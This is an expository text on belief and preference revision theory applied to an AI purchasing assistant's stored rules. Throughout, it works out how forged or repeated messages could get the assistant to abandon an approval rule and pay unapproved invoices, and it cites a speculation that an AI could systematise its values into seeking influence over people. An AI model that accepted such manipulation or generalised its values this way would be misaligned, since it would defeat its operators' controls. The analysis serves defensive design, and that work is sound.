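Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, represent an agent's preferences as a ranking. Suppose the purchasing assistant ranks reliability above speed and speed above price, and the manager says that price now matters more than reliability. Adding this to the old ranking creates a cycle, so the assistant must give up at least one old comparison between neighbours. It could keep reliability above speed, which gives price, reliability, speed, or keep speed above price, which gives speed, price, reliability. Both options reverse two of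 the three original pairs, so the assistant can't choose between them by counting reversals.

Haret and Wallner choose which old comparisons to keep by ranking the comparisons, an idea they trace to the economist Amartya Sen. The agent starts with the input and every old comparison that is not part of a cycle. It then takes the direct comparisons (those between neighbours in the old ranking) in order, from most to least firmly held, and adds each one unless it would create a cycle.

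Four postulates characterise this procedure. The first requires the result to have no cycles and to consist of the input, some of the old direct comparisons and whatever follows from these by transitivity. The second requires keeping every old direct comparison that is not in a cycle with the input. The other two correspond to Superexpansion and Subexpansion. Together, they require that revising by two inputs at once give the same result as revising by the first and then adding the second, if that addition creates no cycle. Haret and Wallner prove that every operator satisfying the four postulates behaves as if it ranked the direct comparisons, and that every such ranking yields an operator that satisfies them.

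The theorem requires the two inputs to be coordinated, a restriction that AGM does not need. Roughly, the second input must not rule out combinations of old comparisons that the first left possible. For example, an agent might hold the ranking 1 > 2 > 3 > 4, with 3 > 4 the least firmly held comparison. The input 4 > 1 makes the agent give up 3 > 4. If the input also includes 3 > 1, the agent can no longer keep both 1 > 2 and 2 > 3, so it drops 2 > 3 and keeps 3 > 4, even though it holds 3 > 4 less firmly.

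Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022), state a version without this restriction for complete rankings, which an agent could go on revising. Their proof assumes that the procedure always produces a complete ranking. It does when the input is a single comparison, but not always when there are more. For example, suppose the agent again starts from 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 and holds 1 > 2 most firmly, then 3 > 4, then 2 > 3. If the input is 3 > 1 and 4 > 2, the agent keeps 1 > 2 and 3 > 4 and drops 2 > 3, which leaves 1 and 4 unranked against each other.

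### Where commitments differ from beliefs

Evidence can show that a belief is false, but it is less clear what could show that a value is. If an unapproved repair saves the firm from a flood, the assistant learns that following the approval rule can do harm, but the manager may still want to keep the rule. Facts still affect goals indirectly. *Supposition and Choice* follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in distinguishing doxastic changes in expected value, which come from changed beliefs, from valuational changes, which come from changed underlying values. An assistant may stop favouring Acme because Acme has raised its prices, or because the firm no longer cares about price. A single list of sentences could record both changes as the removal of "Acme is to be preferred".

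Values can also conflict without either being mistaken. Van Zee and colleagues, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, explain that it is irrational to intend two things one knows to be incompatible, but not irrational to desire both. For example, a firm may want its orders to be both cheap and fast. If the assistant stores "every order is to be the cheapest" and "every order is to be the fastest" as beliefs, it has to give one up as soon as the cheapest option is not the fastest. A preference ranking handles this better because it can put speed above price while still taking price into account.

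The success postulate also needs a different justification for values. One reason to accept a new belief is that it is probably true, whereas accepting a new value from someone else is deference. Haret and Wallner assume that the input comes from an authoritative source, but they deliberately leave the source unspecified, and the question of who should have that authority is separate. Their motivating cases include people whose personal preferences conflict with a moral commitment, which takes priority because it is the new input. In an agent with persistent memory, the commitment is often the older entry, so under the same postulate any later conflicting instruction that counts as authoritative overrides it.

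An agent should sometimes drop a goal because it no longer holds the belief that motivated it, but joint revision does not guarantee this. Suppose the purchasing assistant intends to contact new paper suppliers on Thursday, then learns that its current supplier is not closing. It can still contact them, so the intention remains coherent and P3 requires the assistant to keep it. The planner could prevent this by making the closure a precondition of contacting them, much as Van Zee and colleagues have their robot plan a dinner on the assumption that guests are coming. The assistant would then drop the intention on learning that the supplier is staying open. But if it learned only that the report of the closure was a forgery, and had no other information, it would not believe that the precondition fails, so it would keep the intention. Van Zee and Doder also note that their framework has no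 goals, so an agent can discard an intention but can't replace it with another way of achieving the same end. Haret and Wallner's model contains no beliefs whose loss could make an agent drop a preference.

### Values that change without an input

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent's values can change without contradicting input, when the agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying when it is useful. The process trades simplicity against conservatism, which here means preserving existing values. Ngo worries that an AI system that values appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections with people might systematise those values into the broader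 one of gaining influence over people.

The purchasing assistant's file has a rule about approval and perhaps others about new vendors and long contracts. The assistant could summarise them all as "protect the firm from financial loss". When the pipe bursts, this broader value may favour paying at once.

None of the three models can produce this change. In AGM, the closest thing to revision without new information is revision by a tautology, which by Vacuity leaves a consistent belief set unchanged. If the assistant adds the broader value as a new sentence that contradicts nothing, Vacuity keeps p as well. In the joint framework, P3 and P4 ensure that an empty input leaves coherent intentions unchanged. An empty input to a preference ranking creates no cycle, so every comparison stays. A designer could enter the outcome of systematization as an explicit instruction to withdraw the old rules,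 but the model would then record the change without explaining it. The same difficulty arises for beliefs. Ngo compares systematization to general relativity absorbing Newtonian mechanics as a special case, but the AGM postulates give no weight to simplicity.

A commenter on Ngo's essay objects that an agent with several ultimate values has no reason to replace them with a single value that generates them, though it might use the simpler value as a shortcut. Ngo replies that the old values were underdefined. For example, someone who values honesty may have no settled view of what counts as lying, and a broader value can supply one. This seems a plausible reason for some revision, but an agent could settle such cases one at a time and keep honesty as an ultimate value. Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative.

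### The case for carrying the theory over

Those who think AGM can be applied to goals and values can accept all these differences and reply that it never depended on truth or evidence. Its postulates describe how to accept an input and restore consistency, whatever the reason for accepting it. A legislature that passes a statute must decide which conflicting older laws no longer apply, even though it has not discovered a fact. AGM grew partly out of that problem.

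*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) adds reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Working out and making a revision takes time and effort. Preferences also preserve the results of past reasoning, even when the agent has forgotten the reasons. Finally, people need stable preferences to make long-term plans and to keep a sense of who they are. The first two reasons, and the point about planning, apply readily to an agent whose file lists rules without explaining them. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* develops a related approach in which the more trusted preference commitments stay fixed during a revision.

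Grüne-Yanoff limits the argument to changes that do not result from a change of belief, and accepts that a good enough reason can override conservatism. In one example, a diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. The most conservative response reverses only one other preference. But if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar, the diner may have reason to put Chinese food above both. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that Hansson's AGM-style model cannot easily express the condition that one preference must change if another does.

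The reply is convincing when someone entitled to make a change has already made it. Once the manager puts price above reliability, the assistant needs a consistent way to decide where speed ranks. But an agent that has forgotten the reason for a goal can't tell when that reason no longer holds, so it should store the reason with the goal. The reply also assumes that the input should be accepted. If the assistant treats a forged instruction as authoritative, it will follow the same postulates in adjusting its other commitments to fit.

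## Refusing an input that contradicts a protected belief

Suppose the purchasing assistant receives a message consisting only of ¬p, the claim that not every purchase over $500 needs approval. Success requires it to believe the claim, however highly it ranks p. Non-prioritised revision allows an agent to refuse an input, so the firm can use it to protect p from a direct denial.

### Screening inputs against a core

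David Makinson proposed screened revision in 1997. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, a pre-processor first determines whether to revise at all, and a second operation then revises in a way that protects the privileged beliefs.

*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent with a set of potential core beliefs. The agent's actual core consists of the ones it currently holds. If an input is consistent with the actual core, the agent revises its beliefs. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

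If p is its only potential core belief, the assistant refuses ¬p and every exception to p. For example, the news that Monday's laptop order is a purchase over $500 and needs no approval contradicts p, so the assistant ignores it, even if the manager sent it.

The assistant still accepts the plumber's Saturday message. The message amounts to ¬q, the claim that an urgent repair over $500 needs no approval, and p alone does not rule that out. Since the second stage protects p, the assistant gives up b, its belief that an urgent repair is a purchase, and pays the $900 without asking anyone. To prevent this, the firm has to put b or q in the core as well.

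### The credible set

Hansson and colleagues state the idea more generally. The agent has a credible set C, which contains the inputs it is willing to accept. It revises by those inputs, using an operation ∗ that satisfies the first six AGM postulates, and ignores all others:

K ∘ A = K ∗ A if A ∈ C, and K ∘ A = K otherwise.

So far C could be any set of sentences. Hansson and colleagues consider several conditions on C, each ruling out a different kind of odd behaviour.

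- Closure under logical equivalence: if two sentences are equivalent, C contains both or neither. Without this, the assistant could refuse "not every purchase over $500 needs approval" but accept "some purchase over $500 needs no approval".
- Single-sentence closure: if A is credible, so is everything that A entails. An assistant that refuses ¬p must therefore refuse any longer message that entails ¬p, however good the accompanying story.
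- Disjunctive completeness: if "A or B" is credible, so is A or B on its own. An assistant that refuses both ¬p and ¬b must also refuse "either p or b is false", which would otherwise force it to give one of them up.
- Element consistency: no contradiction is credible.
- Negation completeness: for every A, either A or ¬A is credible. This rules out an agent that would refuse both possible answers to a question.
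- Expansive credibility: if the agent does not believe A, then ¬A is credible. It therefore cannot refuse an input that contradicts none of its beliefs.

They reject one stronger condition, that C contain everything its members jointly imply, because an agent may be open to accepting A and open to accepting ¬A but should not be open to accepting the two together.

For a consistent belief set, Hansson and colleagues prove that the first four conditions all hold exactly when C comes from a core. A core is a set of sentences, and an input is credible if and only if it is consistent with them. Adding negation completeness makes the core consistent. Adding expansive credibility instead means the agent believes everything in its core, as in Makinson's version.

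Under expansive credibility, the assistant still accepts the message "Your manager approved this repair on Friday", because it contradicts nothing the assistant believes. If the firm dropped this condition, it could put "the manager has not approved this repair" in the core without making the assistant believe it. The assistant would then have no opinion about the approval, but would reject any message that the manager had approved the repair, even one from the manager.

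Refusal is also all or nothing. If a message combines ¬p with Acme's new phone number, the assistant ignores both. To allow this, Hansson and colleagues had to weaken the Subexpansion postulate. In their example, an agent refuses the claim that there is a living dinosaur in Australia, but has no opinion on whether Australia has a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. Refusing the dinosaur claim leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, and they are consistent with the tree claim. Subexpansion would therefore make the agent believe the tree claim on hearing both together, which it could do only by accepting the dinosaur claim too. The weaker postulate applies only when the agent accepts the first of the two claims.

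A core determines which inputs the agent accepts, but the agent may stop believing the core after accepting one. Suppose the firm puts only the weaker rule in the core, the one that exempts urgent repairs. The input ¬p is consistent with that rule, so the assistant accepts it. If ∗ is amnesic revision, the assistant then believes only ¬p and its consequences, and it loses the weaker rule. *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision* (Booth, 2005) gives a counterexample of this form. The remedy is to rank every situation in which the core is true as more plausible than any in which it is false.

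An entrenchment ordering can also keep the whole core of protected beliefs through every revision if it drops Maximality, the condition that only logical truths hold the top rank. Hansson and colleagues let other beliefs share that rank and have the agent refuse any input that contradicts one of them. In Grove's model, some situations then lie outside every sphere around the agent's beliefs, and no input can move the agent to them.

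### Doubt without acceptance

An agent may find a claim credible enough to make it drop an opposing belief, but not credible enough to accept. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) describes a method for this case that uses two sets of credible sentences. The agent accepts inputs in the higher set and ignores inputs in neither set. If an input A is in the lower set, the agent keeps only the beliefs in its belief set K that would survive accepting A, written (K ∗ A) ∩ K. This amounts to contraction by ¬A, in which the agent stops believing ¬A without coming to believe A.

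If ¬p is half-credible, the assistant stops believing p but does not come to believe ¬p. That may be sensible when p is a factual claim, but when p is a standing rule it can be as bad as fully accepting ¬p. An assistant with no view on whether purchases need approval has no more reason to ask for approval than one that believes they don't need it. Recovery applies here, so if the manager restates p, the assistant regains every belief it lost with p.

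A firm using this method should keep ¬p out of both sets. One condition that Garapa and colleagues discuss then guarantees that no credible input removes p. An attacker might still request a contraction, asking the assistant to forget p without asserting ¬p. Garapa's *Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* mentions a separate operation for such requests, shielded contraction, in which the agent may keep the belief.

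### Acceptance measured against another belief

Fermé and Rott (2004), in *Revision by comparison*, want agents to accept inputs with different strengths, but doubt that people can attach meaningful numbers to those strengths. In their method, the agent makes the input A at least as entrenched as a reference belief R. For example, a colleague who reports that Graham is negotiating with a large company may be unable to give a probability, but can say that the report is as well confirmed as Graham's offer from a medium-sized one.

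There are four possible results:

1. If R outranks both A and ¬A, the agent accepts A as in AGM.
2. If A already ranks at least as high as R, nothing changes.
3. If ¬A ranks at least as high as R, and R is below the top rank, the agent refuses A and gives up R by severe withdrawal, keeping only beliefs that outrank R.
4. If R and ¬A are both at the top, the agent's beliefs become inconsistent.

To compare how the methods handle ¬p, suppose b and q have rank 1, v (Acme is a pre-cleared vendor) has rank 2, p and q ∨ p have rank 3, and the office address has rank 4. Suppose also that p ∨ b and p ∨ v have rank 4, so b and v would survive the loss of p.

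| Method and setting | Believes p afterwards? | Believes ¬p afterwards? | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened revision, p in the core | Yes | No | None |
| Credibility-limited revision, ¬p not credible | Yes | No | None |
| Credibility-limited revision, ¬p credible | No | Yes | q |
| Two-level revision, ¬p half-credible | No | No | q |
| Revision by comparison with the office address | No | Yes | q |
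| Revision by comparison with v | Yes | No | b, q and v |

In the last row, the assistant refuses the message but still loses three beliefs. It keeps the approval rule but no longer has a view on whether the rule covers urgent repairs. Fermé and Rott reason that if a report is supposed to be as certain as R, and R is too weak to overcome the agent's doubts, the agent will probably end up doubting both the report and R. This is reasonable if the agent chose R as a fair measure of the report, but if the sender chooses R, a refused message can still erase every belief up to R's rank.

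If a message succeeds, revision by comparison with the office address makes ¬p rank as high as the address, which is higher than p ever ranked. If the manager then restates p, again using the address as the reference belief, the address no longer outranks ¬p, so the assistant gives up both and still does not believe p.

### Who decides what belongs in the core

As with entrenchment, the theorems don't determine which beliefs to protect. The conditions on the credible set concern only what an input claims, not who sent it. If the assistant refuses ¬p from the plumber, it must also refuse ¬p from the manager on the day she abolishes the rule. Revision by comparison can take the source into account to some extent, because Fermé and Rott suggest choosing the reference belief by reliability. An agent could then accept a colleague's news at least as firmly as something it learned from a person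 no more trustworthy than the colleague. But if the agent uses a single reference belief for every input, the method becomes very similar to credibility-limited revision.

Booth responds with a second operation that revises the core itself and always succeeds. The agent would use it for sources it considers highly reliable, such as its own observations. Ordinary inputs leave the core unchanged, no matter how often they are repeated. Booth admits that one might expect repetition to weaken a core belief eventually, but finds the stricter policy reasonable when the repetition comes from a single source. The purchasing firm could use the second operation for the manager's instructions and the ordinary one for everything else, provided the assistant can distinguish those instructions from other inputs.

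In Booth's model, a refused input can still take effect later. His example is a six-year-old who comes home claiming to have had lunch at school with King Gustav. The parent dismisses the story, then sees on the television news that the king visited a local school, and now believes the child. The model stores every input the agent has received. Once the core changes, the agent accepts a previously refused input if the new core no longer contradicts it.

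This is a sensible way to treat the child, but it could be dangerous for the assistant. Suppose p and b are in the core and the assistant has refused the plumber's ¬q. Months later, the manager wants to exempt stationery and tells the assistant that not every purchase over $500 needs approval. If q leaves the core along with p, the assistant will start to believe the plumber's old message.

*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* treats a similar case by dropping single-sentence closure, so that an agent can refuse a claim on its own but accept it together with an explanation. People often change their minds this way. But an assistant that reads email from strangers is then no longer guaranteed to refuse ¬p when it comes with an explanation, so an attacker might get it to accept ¬p by writing a plausible one.

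### When the credible set itself changes

Expansive credibility makes the credible set depend on what the agent currently believes, so accepting one input can change which inputs it will accept next. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle, 2021) studies these changes, building on the version of credibility-limited revision for repeated revision in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* (Booth, Fermé and colleagues). It defines the scope as the set of sentences that the agent would believe after receiving them as inputs. In its example, an agent believes that Karl is a camel with one hump or two. The agent is open to either answer at first, but after accepting that Karl has two humps, it may refuse the claim that he has none.

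Sauerwald and colleagues formulate several principles for how the scope might change and work out what each requires. Two would matter a great deal to the purchasing firm. Under "denial of contrary", an agent that accepts a claim afterwards refuses anything that contradicts it. If the assistant accepted the plumber's claim about Friday's approval, it would refuse the manager's reply that she had approved nothing. Under "change of mind", an agent that refuses a claim accepts it the next time, so an attacker would only need to send ¬p twice. A firm could avoid the second problem by requiring that a refusal leave the scope unchanged, a requirement that combines two of the other principles.

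Sauerwald and colleagues define a class of operators, called inherence-limited, that fix which inputs are acceptable. The agent has a list of admissible situations that never changes, and it accepts an input only if the input is true in at least one of them. It then believes what holds in the most plausible of the admissible situations where the input is true. They prove that the only operators that are both inherence-limited and credibility-limited are AGM operators, which accept every input.

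Credibility-limited revision requires every situation that the agent currently considers possible to be admissible. The theorem assumes that the agent could hold any consistent set of beliefs, so for each situation there is a state in which the agent considers only that situation possible. If the list of admissible situations is the same in every state, it must therefore contain every situation.

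A firm can avoid this result if its assistant starts out believing p and changes its beliefs only through the operator. The assistant then never reaches a state without p, so the theorem's assumption fails, and a fixed list of situations in which p is true is enough.

But agents can lose a rule in other ways, as Yue's agent did during compaction. Suppose the assistant has lost p this way and its remaining beliefs don't imply it. Under credibility-limited revision, the assistant must then accept ¬p if someone sends it, because ¬p contradicts nothing it believes. Makinson's actual core doesn't protect p here, because it includes p only while the assistant believes p. An inherence-limited assistant whose admissible situations all make p true would refuse ¬p, and would regain p with the next input it accepted.

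That makes a fixed list attractive for protecting commitments, but it does not guarantee Vacuity. The assistant may refuse an input that is consistent with all its beliefs, or accept one and lose an old belief. In an example from Sauerwald and colleagues, accepting such an input causes an agent to reverse one of its existing beliefs.

Memory files also tend to violate credibility-limited revision's assumption that an agent's beliefs are consistent. Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces (including supplementary material)*, shows that if an agent can ever be in an inconsistent state, no operator satisfies the usual postulates. These require every revision to produce a consistent result, and an agent that refuses an input to keep its existing beliefs. An agent with inconsistent beliefs that receives a contradiction cannot meet both requirements, whether it accepts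 the input or refuses it. A file with two conflicting delivery times is enough to create this problem. Sauerwald repairs the theory by dropping the first requirement and adding two others. The format of memory files is less of an obstacle, since Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2020), in *Credibility-limited base revision*, define twenty classes of credibility-limited operators for belief bases.

*A semantic approach to non-prioritized belief revision* describes a further variant, in which the agent compares its present state with the one that would result from accepting the input and refuses if the difference exceeds a threshold. The agent would refuse ¬p if losing the approval rule counted as a large enough change. But it would still accept a series of messages that each exempted one more kind of purchase, if every step stayed below the threshold.

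## Repeated revision and gradual overwriting

Limiting the size of each change does not limit the total change. The agent's plausibility ordering determines how it responds to each message. AGM does not specify how that ordering changes after a message, so it cannot predict what a series of messages will do to the approval rule.

### What a single revision leaves open

Consider only p (every purchase over $500 needs approval) and v (Acme is a pre-cleared vendor). They allow four possible situations. Suppose the purchasing assistant ranks these as follows, most plausible first:

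[p v], [p ¬v], [¬p v], [¬p ¬v]

Each pair of brackets encloses one level of equally plausible situations. The assistant believes whatever is true in every situation in the first level, currently p and v.

A message arrives claiming that Acme is pre-cleared if and only if the approval rule no longer applies (v ↔ ¬p). The claim is true only in [p ¬v] and [¬p v]. Under AGM, the assistant moves to the more plausible of the two, [p ¬v], so it gives up v and keeps p.

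*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) explains that the AGM postulates fix the first level of the new ordering but leave the rest unrestricted. There are thirteen ways to arrange the remaining three situations, counting ties. If the next message is v, some of these arrangements lead the assistant to keep p and others lead it to believe ¬p. The assistant's beliefs after the first message are the same in all thirteen cases, so nobody could tell from them whether it would keep p.

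The thirteen differ in the assistant's conditional beliefs. An agent conditionally believes B given A if it would believe B after revising by A. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that AGM is too weak to preserve such beliefs sensibly, and so permits bad responses to a sequence of observations.

### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl changed belief revision theory so that an agent revises an epistemic state, which contains its beliefs and everything that determines how it will revise them later, such as a plausibility ordering.

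They also added four postulates. In the table, E is an epistemic state, and "A, then B" means revising E by A and then by B. The last column gives the equivalent condition on the ordering when the agent revises by A.

| Postulate | In words | Effect on the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If B entails A, the agent has the same beliefs after A, then B as after B alone. | Situations where A is true keep their order among themselves. |
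| DP2 | If B entails ¬A, the agent has the same beliefs after A, then B as after B alone. | Situations where A is false keep their order among themselves. |
| DP3 | If the agent would believe A after B alone, it believes A after A, then B. | If a situation where A is true ranks strictly above one where A is false, it still does. |
| DP4 | If the agent would not believe ¬A after B alone, it does not believe ¬A after A, then B. | If a situation where A is true ranks at least as high as one where A is false, it still does. |

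If Bel(E) is the set of beliefs in state E, DP1 requires that Bel(E ∗ A ∗ B) = Bel(E ∗ B) whenever B entails A. Together, the conditions allow revision by A to move situations where A is true past those where it is false in plausibility, but not the reverse, and they require the order within each group to stay the same.

Applied to the first message, the postulates reduce the thirteen arrangements to three. The situation [¬p ¬v] has to come last. DP2 keeps it below [p v], since the message is false in both, and DP3 keeps it below [¬p v], where the message is true. Only the order of [p v] and [¬p v] remains open:

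- [p ¬v], [p v], [¬p v], [¬p ¬v]. If v arrives next, the assistant believes p.
- [p ¬v], [p v, ¬p v], [¬p ¬v]. If v arrives next, it has no view on p.
- [p ¬v], [¬p v], [p v], [¬p ¬v]. If v arrives next, it believes ¬p.

So the postulates rule out most of the possibilities, but not the disagreement about the approval rule.

DP2 can also make an agent lose information that later evidence doesn't contradict. Suppose the plumber reports in one message that a pipe has burst and that Acme can come today, then writes again to say that Acme can't come. The second message contradicts the first taken as a whole, so DP2 requires the assistant to believe what it would have believed if the first message had never arrived, and it may forget about the burst pipe. If the plumber had sent the two facts in separate messages, the assistant could have dropped the claim about Acme and kept the one about the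 pipe. How a memory system divides text into entries can therefore affect what the agent later forgets.

In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams prove a related inconsistency between the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and a principle proposed by the logician Rohit Parikh. Parikh's principle is that if an agent's beliefs divide into separate subjects, news about one subject should leave its beliefs about the others unchanged. An engineer who wants both has to weaken either the postulates or the principle.

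### Three ways to reorder the situations

Three well-known operators satisfy the postulates. In each, the most plausible situations where the input A is true become the new first level, as AGM requires, but the operators rank the other situations differently.

**Natural revision** changes nothing else. Boutilier (1992), in *Sequences of Revisions*, introduced it and showed that it preserves as much conditional information as possible.

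The logician Abhaya Nayak developed **lexicographic revision**, which ranks every situation where A is true above every situation where A is false and keeps the old order within each group.

**Restrained revision**, due to Booth and Meyer, does what natural revision does and also breaks ties. If two situations were on the same level and A is true in only one of them, that one now ranks higher.

An example from Darwiche and Pearl shows why the ties matter. Someone sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, and then sees that it is red. An expert examines it and says that it isn't a bird. It would be odd to stop believing that it is red, but natural revision allows exactly this. At first the observer has no view on colour, so the ordering is

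[bird red, bird ¬red], [¬bird red, ¬bird ¬red].

When the observer sees that the animal is red, natural revision makes a red bird the most plausible situation but leaves the two non-bird situations, red and not red, tied. When the expert rules out a bird, the observer is left with that tie and again has no view on the colour. Restrained revision would have broken the tie in favour of red, and lexicographic revision would have ranked both red situations above the others. With either method, the observer would still believe that the animal is red.

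Booth and Meyer therefore propose a further postulate: an agent that learns A and then B should still believe A if A is consistent with what the agent would have believed after learning B alone. This excludes natural revision. They call the remaining operators admissible. Of these, restrained revision changes the ordering least and lexicographic revision changes it most.

### Two messages that never deny the rule

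Suppose the purchasing assistant receives both messages, first v ↔ ¬p and then v. Each on its own is consistent with p, the approval rule.

| Stage | Lexicographic | Natural and restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [p v], [p ¬v], [¬p v], [¬p ¬v] | [p v], [p ¬v], [¬p v], [¬p ¬v] |
| After v ↔ ¬p | [p ¬v], [¬p v], [p v], [¬p ¬v] | [p ¬v], [p v], [¬p v], [¬p ¬v] |
| After v | [¬p v], [p v], [p ¬v], [¬p ¬v] | [p v], [p ¬v], [¬p v], [¬p ¬v] |
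| Final beliefs | ¬p and v | p and v |

Under lexicographic revision, the first message moves the two situations where it is true, [p ¬v] and [¬p v], above the other two. The assistant still believes p. The second message then moves the two situations where v is true to the top. [¬p v] ranks above [p v] because of the first message, so the assistant ends up believing that the approval rule no longer applies, although no message contained that claim.

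After the first message, natural revision moves only [p ¬v] to the top. The second message is true in [p v] and [¬p v], and [p v] still ranks higher, so natural revision moves [p v] to the top. This restores the original ordering exactly and removes the first message's effect. The assistant keeps p but now believes that the first message's claim is false. Restrained revision gives the same result at each step because this ordering has no ties to break.

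Lexicographic revision is reasonable here because the two messages together entail ¬p, so if both are true, the rule has lapsed. The other operators keep p only by discarding the first message.

Booth and Meyer describe a case with the same structure in which forgetting looks right. On holiday, someone sees a distant creature that is clearly red. A local says that since it is red, it must be a bird. The creature comes closer and turns out not to be a bird. Under lexicographic revision, the observer keeps the local's claim and concludes that the creature isn't red, despite having seen its colour. Darwiche and Pearl had used an opposite case. A detective believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then receives persuasive evidence against John and, later, against Mary. Under restrained revision the detective clears John, but under lexicographic revision the detective concludes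 that both are guilty, which Darwiche and Pearl consider the right answer.

The oldest belief has the best support in the first case, and the newer evidence does in the second. None of the three operators can distinguish these cases, because they use only the ordering and the inputs. If a firm enters its rules before strangers' emails arrive, the situation is closer to the holiday case.

The choice of operator also affects whether screening works. Suppose the assistant refuses every message that contradicts p on its own. Both messages pass, but lexicographic revision still removes p. Under natural or restrained revision, no number of messages that pass the screen can remove p if the assistant starts by ranking every situation where p is true above every situation where it is false. Any message that passes is true in some situation where p holds, so the most plausible situations where the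 message is true are all ones where p holds. The assistant moves only these to the top. Restrained revision also breaks ties, but no situation where p is true is tied with one where it is false. Every situation where p is true therefore stays above every situation where it is false.

The guarantee fails if the ordering starts differently. An assistant that initially ranked [¬p v] above [p ¬v] would give up p after accepting only the first message.

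### Small changes that add up

An agent can also change its plausibility ordering without changing its beliefs. *Expressiveness of Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Change Operators* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2026) studies improvement operators, which make an input more plausible but don't necessarily make the agent believe it right away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a change can make it easier for the agent to accept the input later.

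One of their examples, the shifting operator, gives each situation a numerical rank, with 0 for the most plausible. If the input contradicts the agent's beliefs, the rank of every situation where the input is true falls by 1. Otherwise, the rank of every situation where the input is false rises by 1. The table shows what happens when an assistant receives ¬p three times.

| Stage | p v | p ¬v | ¬p v | ¬p ¬v | Beliefs |
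|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | p and v |
| After the first ¬p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | p and v |
| After the second ¬p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | v, no view on p |
| After the third ¬p | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | ¬p and v |

The first message doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, so an operator who compared them before and after would find no difference, but it removes half of the rule's protection. In general, if the nearest situation without the rule has rank n, the assistant stops believing the rule after n messages and believes the opposite after one more, so a higher rank only delays the loss.

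That is sensible if the messages come from independent witnesses. If one sender repeats the same claim, the repetition adds no evidence, yet the operator counts every copy. Booth's core avoids this because ordinary inputs never weaken it, but that also means independent witnesses can't weaken it.

### What a sequence of inputs can reach

Most work on iterated revision uses postulates to constrain individual changes. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, instead studies which orderings an agent can reach through some sequence of inputs. He considers ten operators, including several that merge levels.

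Severe revision is one of these. The agent moves the most plausible situations where the input is true to the top. It then merges into a single level all the other situations that had ranked at least as high as these. For example, suppose the assistant has the original ordering and accepts ¬p. The result is

[¬p v], [p v, p ¬v], [¬p ¬v].

The manager now restates p. The assistant moves to the merged level, where it believes p but no longer has a view on v. Under natural revision it would have recovered v, because [p v] would still have ranked above [p ¬v]. Severe revision therefore loses distinctions among the situations that an input displaces.

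Moderate severe and deep severe revision lift all the situations where the input is true, but differ in how much they merge. Very radical revision keeps the order among these situations and puts all others in a single bottom level. Full meet revision always leaves two levels, the new first level and everything else. Plain severe revision merges one more level than severe revision.

Liberatore's main results are as follows. Total ignorance means that all situations are on one level, so that the agent believes only logical truths.

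| Operators | Can reverse any ordering | Can make unequal situations equal | Can build any ordering from total ignorance | Can return to total ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, lexicographic, restrained | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Severe, moderate severe, deep severe, very radical | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain severe, full meet | No | Yes | No | No |
| Radical | No | Yes | No | Yes |

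The operators in the second row can turn any ordering into any other except total ignorance.

The first three operators can reverse any ordering. To prove this for natural revision, let the levels be C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ, most plausible first. The agent receives a sentence true exactly in C₀, then one true exactly in C₁, and so on down to Cₙ. Natural revision moves each of these levels to the top in turn and keeps the others in the same order, so the final order is Cₙ, …, C₁, C₀. Lexicographic and restrained revision give the same result as natural revision when the input is true only within a single level, so the same sequence works for them.

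For the purchasing assistant, the first of these inputs changes nothing, and three more complete the reversal:

1. "p and not v" gives [p ¬v], [p v], [¬p v], [¬p ¬v].
2. "not p, and v" gives [¬p v], [p ¬v], [p v], [¬p ¬v].
3. "neither p nor v" gives [¬p ¬v], [¬p v], [p ¬v], [p v].

The situation the assistant once thought most likely is now the one it considers least likely.

The same operators can't make unequal situations equal because they split levels but never merge them. Each level after a revision lies inside a single earlier level, so two situations that start on different levels stay on different levels after any number of revisions.

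Under the operators in the first two rows, no rank alone protects a commitment against enough accepted inputs. For the assistant's beliefs, this already follows from AGM's Success postulate, under which a single message of ¬p can remove p. Liberatore's results show that a sequence of inputs can also change the rest of the ordering, including which exceptions and fallback rules the assistant would adopt next.

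The results describe what is possible in principle, and a full reversal could take a great many inputs. Twenty independent yes-or-no sentences give more than a million situations. If each situation has its own level, the sequence in the proof needs an input for almost every situation. Liberatore warns that the number of revisions matters when judging an operator. But an attacker rarely needs a full reversal. To get the assistant to pay one invoice, the attacker only has to change the first level, and two messages were enough to do this in the lexicographic case.

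### Permanent exclusion

Radical revision can put situations permanently out of reach. The agent keeps the order among the situations where the input is true and sends all the others to the last level. Unless it starts from total ignorance, it treats whatever was already on the last level as impossible, even if the input is true there. If the assistant receives p this way, its original ordering becomes

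[p v], [p ¬v], [¬p v, ¬p ¬v].

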